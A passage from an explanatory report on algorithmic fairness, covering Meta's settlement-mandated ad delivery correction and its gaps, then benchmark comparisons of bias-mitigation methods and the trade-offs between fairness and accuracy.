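With the system on, an advertisement reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each thousand people reached cost 12.0% more. Because the budgets were equal, these figures largely measure the same loss. A likely reason is that the system gives up some cheap impressions and bids more for expensive ones. The two versions ran on separate lists of voters to avoid bidding against each other, so differences in competition may account for part of the result.

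With the system off, Meta showed the hair product advertisement disproportionately to Black women. With it on, both groups being compared lost reach in four of six pairs, a case of levelling down. This is weaker evidence about housing than it seems, because the system was moving the hair advertisement away from the people most likely to want it, whereas an advertisement for a flat might reach too few Black users to begin with.

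*An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023) reports that Meta extended the system to job and credit advertisements in October 2023. This extension is a voluntary commitment rather than a legal one, and no agreed targets apply to these advertisements.

| How the researchers declared the hair advertisement | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| Not declared | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
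| Housing | 43–44% |

Against the estimated baseline of 42%, the job and credit versions would have exceeded the 10% limit for housing. One advertisement shown to three audiences is a small sample, but it suggests that Meta enforces the constraint less strictly where the law does not require it.

### What the settlement terms permit

One weakness in the settlement's terms is that they require Meta to balance impressions rather than the number of people who see an advertisement. If an audience is half men and half women, Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman and still have a variance of zero.

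Coverage also gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political advertisements to see how much this could matter. The racial target requires only 81% of advertisements with over 1,000 impressions to meet the limit. If Meta exempted the largest 19%, the limit would not apply to 79% of all impressions. They found no evidence that Meta does this, but could not rule it out from the published coverage figures. They recommend setting separate targets for large and small advertisers and measuring people reached instead of impressions.

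The eligible audience is a limited standard. If a landlord chooses a mostly white area, a mostly white audience satisfies the constraint. The Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability, national origin and families with children, but the targets cover only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

### Correcting the result without finding the cause

Meta argues that the system addresses an acknowledged problem without waiting for agreement on how to define fairness in advertising. Meta (2023) accepts that users' interests and activity can skew delivery even when the advertiser cannot target a group. Austin presents the system as a way to make delivery more equitable while protecting privacy. When the system launched, the U.S. Department of Justice concluded that it would substantially reduce the differences in delivery.

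A good reason to constrain the final audience directly is that this catches a skew from any source. Suppose Meta removed all information about race from its click predictions, so that users A and B both had a predicted chance of 1.2% and the flat advertisement had a value of 0.14 for each. If other advertisers competed harder for A, so that the best rival's value was 0.15 for A and 0.135 for B, only B would see the flat. The prediction model would not have caused this difference, so inspecting it would not reveal the problem.

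The system masks the underlying tendency but does not remove it, as the researchers' undeclared advertisements were still skewed. The skew can return whenever Meta relaxes the constraint or an advertiser fails to declare an advertisement. A landlord also cannot discover whether predicted clicks, the quality score or rival bids caused an uneven audience, because Meta does not disclose these values or the multiplier. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, criticised the gaps in the compliance reports in 2023 and called for audits fully independent of Meta.

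Imana and colleagues also tried a more transparent method, splitting a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the large majority of tests, this method reached more people in each group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. However, equal budgets do not guarantee equal audiences, and housing advertisers are not allowed to target by race or sex, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. Assigning money to users by estimated race might also lead to a claim of disparate treatment, a risk that also worries lenders who train models with race data. Meta's more opaque design avoids using an individual's race in the bid. A simpler change would be to require that the correction not reduce total impressions, or to make Meta bear part of the cost.

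### After the settlement, and in Europe

The settlement expired on 27 June 2026. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, and it is unclear whether Meta still runs the system. The U.S. Department of Justice's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest covering the period to August 2024. The government's promise not to sue Meta over the same allegations ended with the settlement, but a new federal case seems unlikely because the government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025. The older limits on targeting were still in force in May 2026, when Meta updated its *Special Ad Categories*, which bars advertisers of housing, jobs and financial products from selecting users by sex or ZIP code in the United States, Canada and Europe.

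European equality bodies have also ruled on delivery. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by sex. France's Defender of Rights, an independent ombudsman, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 and classed the practice as indirect discrimination. Both cases drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which placed job advertisements without targeting either sex and compared how many men and women saw them. Neither body's findings are binding, so neither could impose a constraint like the American one. Meta had already built a system to balance job advertisements by sex, but Austin's updates, which end in December 2023, mention its use only in the United States and Canada.

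## Standard datasets: many correction methods tested side by side

The organisations described so far each tried only a few corrections on their own data, so it is hard to tell whether a result came from the method or the data. Researchers who propose a new correction usually test it on public datasets, where anyone can run rival methods on the same records. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) identifies 341 publications on such methods. But *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that 90% of fairness papers use no more than three datasets.

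### The datasets and their faults

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | whether a person in the 1994 US census data earned over $50,000 |
| COMPAS | 5,278 to 7,214 | whether a defendant reoffended within two years |
| German Credit | 1,000 | whether a borrower was a good credit risk |
| Credit Default | 30,000 | whether a credit card customer missed a payment |
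| MEPS | about 15,800 | whether a person used a lot of health care |

Models trained on the Adult dataset predict whether a person earned over $50,000, which 31% of men and 11% of women did. A lower cutoff could produce a different gap between men and women. The task also doesn't correspond to any real decision, so nobody can say whether wrongly predicting a high income is worse than wrongly predicting a low one.

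COMPAS has more serious problems. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) rejects it because of measurement bias and label leakage, meaning the inputs reveal part of the answer. Researchers also filter the records differently. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) uses 5,278 records, while *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses 7,214, so two results on COMPAS may describe different sets of people.

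Cruz and Hardt also rejected German Credit, which dates from 1973 to 1975 and encodes personal details in a way that makes a borrower's sex impossible to recover. Several comparisons still report a gap between men and women in this dataset. MEPS, a US survey of medical spending, has the same fault as the health-risk score, because its target is use of care rather than need.

### Separate cut-offs for each group

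The simplest correction, proposed by Hardt, Price and Srebro in 2016, changes only the model's outputs. As *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (2023) describes, their method gives each group its own cut-off if the model produces scores, and flips some decisions at random if the model produces only yes-or-no answers.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and its predictions are accurate for both.

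| Predicted chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 | 200 |
| 60% | 125 | 500 |
| 20% | 75 | 300 |

810 people in group A and 540 in group B would repay. With a cut-off of 80% for both groups, the bank approves 720 of those 810 people, a true positive rate of 89%, but only 180 of the 540, a rate of 33%. It can equalise the rates by lowering group B's cut-off to 60%, or by refusing 500 of group A's safest applicants at random. The last row of the table assumes that the bank earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default.

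| | One cut-off | Lower cut-off for B | Fewer loans to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, A | 89% | 89% | 33% |
| True positive rate, B | 33% | 89% | 33% |
| Precision, A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Precision, B | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 72.5% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| Profit | 500 | 0 | 250 |

Both corrections satisfy equal opportunity. The first gives loans to 300 more people who would repay and 200 who would default, which eliminates the bank's profit. The second is levelling down, which in this example is the most profitable way to equalise the true positive rates. A rule that requires only equal true positive rates would therefore give the bank a reason to refuse people who would repay.

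Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. With the lower cut-off for B, these are 42% for A and 48% for B. To close that gap without changing the true positive rates, the bank would have to make worse decisions about group A, replacing some safe borrowers with risky ones.

In the middle row of applicants, two people each have a 60% chance of repaying, but the bank approves one and refuses the other because of their group. This is legally difficult because it is much closer to disparate treatment than using race during training, which already worries American lenders. In hiring, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bans different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

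### Seventeen methods in 2022

Chen and colleagues ran the largest comparison of its time, testing 17 methods on eight tasks. The tasks came from five datasets, because the researchers counted sex and race in Adult, for example, as separate tasks. They also counted different settings of three methods separately, so there were 12 distinct methods. They judged each by 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness.

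Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases, and performance fell significantly in 53%. In 25% of cases, both got worse. The share of cases with better fairness ranged from 24% to 59% depending on the fairness measure, and even the best method beat the others in only 30% of cases. Some of these failures are to be expected, because methods designed to equalise one quantity were also tested on others. Still, a developer who applied a method from a software library without checking the results had about a 50% chance of making the model fairer.

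### Comparing methods on equal terms

Many later papers reported that their method beat separate cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted these comparisons. First, the new method often used a better underlying model. Second, it usually left a small gap between groups, while researchers used cut-offs to close the gap completely, which costs more accuracy. To fix the second error, they wrote software that finds the cut-offs which

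minimise the number of errors

subject to |TPR_A − TPR_B| ≤ r and |FPR_A − FPR_B| ≤ r

where r is the gap the user will tolerate. To fix the first, they introduced "unprocessing", which removes the effect of a correction on a model's decisions. Suppose a corrected model is 78% accurate with a gap of 5 points, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 30. Neither is better on both counts. But if the corrected model reaches only 80% with the cut-offs that maximise its accuracy, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. Adjusting the ordinary model's cut-offs until its gap is also 5 points will then probably give the better result.

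The full experiment had four steps.

1. Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each dataset, using 20 combinations of learning method and correction with 50 settings each.
2. They unprocessed every model and measured its accuracy.
3. They selected the single most accurate one, without considering fairness.
4. They adjusted that model's cut-offs for each permitted gap and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on new data.

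The main datasets were five tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. On every task, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The same was true on MEPS and when the researchers compared two racial groups instead of four. They trained 11,000 models in total.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If a score already contains all the information the features hold about the outcome, the only remaining choice is which cutoff to use for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved a version of this for scores that are close to the best possible, although other researchers have constructed exceptions. Modern methods probably produce near-optimal scores on tables of this kind. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, where scores may be further from the best possible.

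In three of the five census tasks, however, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with one of the more elaborate corrections. In two of these tasks the correction altered the training data, and in the third it was a constraint applied during training. Extra computing may explain part of this, because one popular constraint method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Hardt also helped invent the winning method, though the code and detailed results are public. The most important limitation is that the winning method can be used only when each person's group is known at the time of the decision.

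### Rankings that depend on the measure

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight conventional corrections with eight that use a large language model, on six tasks from Adult, COMPAS and Credit Default. The table shows some of the results for sex in Adult, with gaps in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners that the model classifies correctly. The last row is a calculation for comparison.

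| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Selection rate gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 84.9% | 76.8% | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Correlation tuning | 84.5% | 75.1% | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 73.9% | 4.8 | 21.8 |
| Random flipping for equalised odds | 82.6% | 73.9% | 10.5 | 3.7 |
| Reject option classification | 77.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| Language model with selected examples | 81.7% | 66.3% | 8.8 | 2.8 |
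| Predicting a low income for everyone | about 75% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Reject option classification changes predictions close to the cut-off, in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. It had the smallest selection rate gap of the eight conventional methods, but its true positive rate gap was larger than with no correction. Adversarial training had the same problem. This happens because a perfect model on this data would have a selection rate gap of 20 points and no gap in true positive rates. Pushing the selection rate gap towards zero means predicting high incomes too readily for women or too rarely for men, which creates a gap in true positive rates.

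The ranking also depends on the performance measure. Reject option classification reduced ordinary accuracy more than any other method in the table, but its balanced accuracy was higher than the uncorrected model's. The last row shows why a small gap alone proves little, and some published methods come close to that extreme. Oldfield and colleagues found that a method called Learned Fair Representations labelled all 1,000 German Credit applicants as good risks. In COMPAS, it cut the number of favourable labels from 2,795 to 161.

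Correlation tuning did better than the random flipping method on accuracy and on the true positive rate gap. This doesn't necessarily contradict Cruz and Hardt, because the version of random flipping in the widely used software library flips finished decisions and ignores how close each score was to the cut-off, which is information that separate cut-offs would use.

*Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) rated reject option classification much more favorably than Li and colleagues did. It tested seven ways of adjusting a model's outputs on 17 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, including records on diabetes, heart disease and depression. Reject option classification was one of the two methods with the best balance of fairness and performance. The other lowered a group's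 cut-off until the model detected as large a share of cases in that group as in the whole population. Dang and colleagues set reject option classification to reduce the gap in true positive rates, then judged it partly by that gap. Li and colleagues' version behaved as if it was set to equalize selection rates, so the two studies probably tested the same method with different goals.

The clinical study also measured side effects on attributes that the correction ignored. Correcting for one attribute with reject option classification widened the equalised odds gap for another in 36% of cases, and the second method did so in 18%. For example, a hospital might lower the cut-off for women from 0.5 to 0.4. If more white women than other women score between those values, the change will help white patients most and may widen a racial gap. Such harm was more common in the medical datasets, where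 protected attributes were more often negatively correlated. On average, two other methods, calibrated equalised odds and FACT, failed to reduce even the gap they targeted.

### Language models against conventional corrections

The language-model methods in Li and colleagues' study turned each record into a sentence and gave GPT-4o-mini 16 labelled examples, chosen in different ways to reduce bias. Averaged over the six tasks, the conventional methods had gaps about half as large as the language-model methods and were 11% more accurate in relative terms. They were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons. The overall result on Adult was the same with GPT-5 and three other stronger models, though it may not hold for models released since.

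Some individual results were good despite the averages, such as the one in the table, but earlier studies had reported success more generally. Li and colleagues traced this partly to test sets with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of high and low earners in each group. The average selection rate gap by sex in Adult was 7.4 points on such a set and 16.2 on a random sample. Balancing the labels removes the real income difference between men and women from the test set, so a model that predicts well will automatically select both groups at similar rates.

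The true positive rate gap by sex hardly changed, from 9.3 to 8.9 points, because it compares only people who actually had high incomes. The gap by race rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points, but this may be partly noise. Each test set had 512 records, and a random sample of that size from Adult contains fewer than 20 high-earning women, so one extra error changes their true positive rate by more than five points. Estimates for small racial groups are no more reliable.

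Fine-tuning the language models on all the training data worked better than showing them 16 examples. The fine-tuned models had fairness gaps similar to those of the conventional methods, with no significant advantage in any of the 18 comparisons. Fine-tuning cost an average of $8.32 and took 1.1 hours per task and method, while logistic regression takes seconds.

### Evolved weights and edited group labels

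Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, tried to improve on the reweighting formula that Amsterdam's method resembled. Their software starts with 20 random sets of weights, with one weight for each combination of group and outcome. It trains models with each set, keeps the sets that give the best combinations of fairness and performance, mixes and alters them, and repeats this for 50 generations. The researchers compared the evolved weights with the standard formula's weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets. The table shows the number of datasets on which the evolved weights were significantly better than at least one alternative.

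| | Statistical parity | False negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 11 | 3 |
| AUC | 10 | 6 |

The evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 datasets when scored on accuracy and statistical parity, but on only two when scored on accuracy and false negative rates. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring method, which gives higher scores to methods that offer a wide range of trade-offs. Searching through 1,000 sets of weights produces a wider range than retraining with one fixed set.

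Saini and colleagues also suggest that statistical parity is easier to improve without helping anyone. In their small example, a model selects nobody from group A and three of the four people in group B. After reweighting, it selects one person from group B and still nobody from group A. The gap in selection rates falls from 75 to 25 percentage points and accuracy stays at 67%, but one qualified person in group B is no longer selected.

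Xiao and colleagues' correlation tuning edits the training records instead of weighting them. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women have the favourable label. Changing the recorded sex of 20 of those 60 men to female leaves 40 favourable labels among 80 men and 60 among 120 women. Both rates are then 50%, so sex no longer predicts the outcome. A second version compensates for proxies by searching for the number of changes that gives the best mix of fairness and performance.

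Across ten tasks and six types of model, the simple version reduced the selection rate gap by 57% and the true positive rate gap by 41%. The second version reduced them by 47% and 51%, so which version is better depends on the measure. Neither had much effect on attributes it did not target, but two other methods that generate new training records roughly doubled the selection rate gap for those attributes.

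Correlation tuning is more like separate cut-offs than it seems, because it can work only if the model uses the protected attribute when it makes decisions. It changes only the recorded group, so a model that doesn't use sex as an input would train on exactly the same data as before.

### What each correction requires

None of these methods requires new records, but all of them need group data at some stage.

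| Correction | Retraining | Group needed for each decision | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs | none | yes | very low |
| Standard reweighting | once | no | about the same as ordinary training |
| Correlation tuning, simple version | once | yes | about the same as ordinary training |
| Constraint during training | repeated in some methods | usually no | about ten times ordinary training for one popular method |
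| Evolved weights | 1,000 sets of weights, each tested with ten models | no | thousands of times ordinary training |

Where the law forbids using group membership in decisions, reweighting or a training constraint is more realistic than separate cut-offs for each group, though both methods depend on inputs that act as proxies for membership. Practice doesn't follow the benchmark results closely. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public software projects that use fairness libraries and found that corrections during training were the most common. Developers often asked one another which method to use and what fairness meant in their case.

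### When fairness really costs accuracy

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If the labels are correct and base rates differ, even a perfect model must make mistakes to satisfy statistical parity. In Adult, it would have to mislabel about 6% of people to select men and women at the same rate. Requiring equal error rates reduces accuracy only if the model is imperfect, because exact equality then limits performance for every group to what the model can achieve for the group it predicts least well. Better features for that group would reduce this loss, and so would tolerating a small gap.

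Biased labels can make a correction appear to reduce accuracy when it actually improves it. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are qualified for a job, but past recruiters recorded 10 of the qualified women as unqualified. On a test set with the same errors, a model that reproduces the records scores 100%, and a model that judges everyone correctly scores 95%. Switching to the second model lowers the score even though it raises true accuracy from 95% to 100%. Researchers can't detect this on a benchmark unless they have better labels, which is a particular problem for COMPAS, where the label depends on whom the police arrest.

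A poor starting model can instead make it seem that fairness requires no loss of accuracy. If the original model was badly tuned, a correction that involves more training or a wider search may improve both accuracy and fairness, but the same effort without the correction might do so too. Gillis and colleagues found less discriminatory lending models without raising either error rate, which shows that such room for improvement is common. To measure the accuracy lost to fairness itself, a developer has to tune the uncorrected model just as thoroughly and then compare the two models at the same size of gap between groups.
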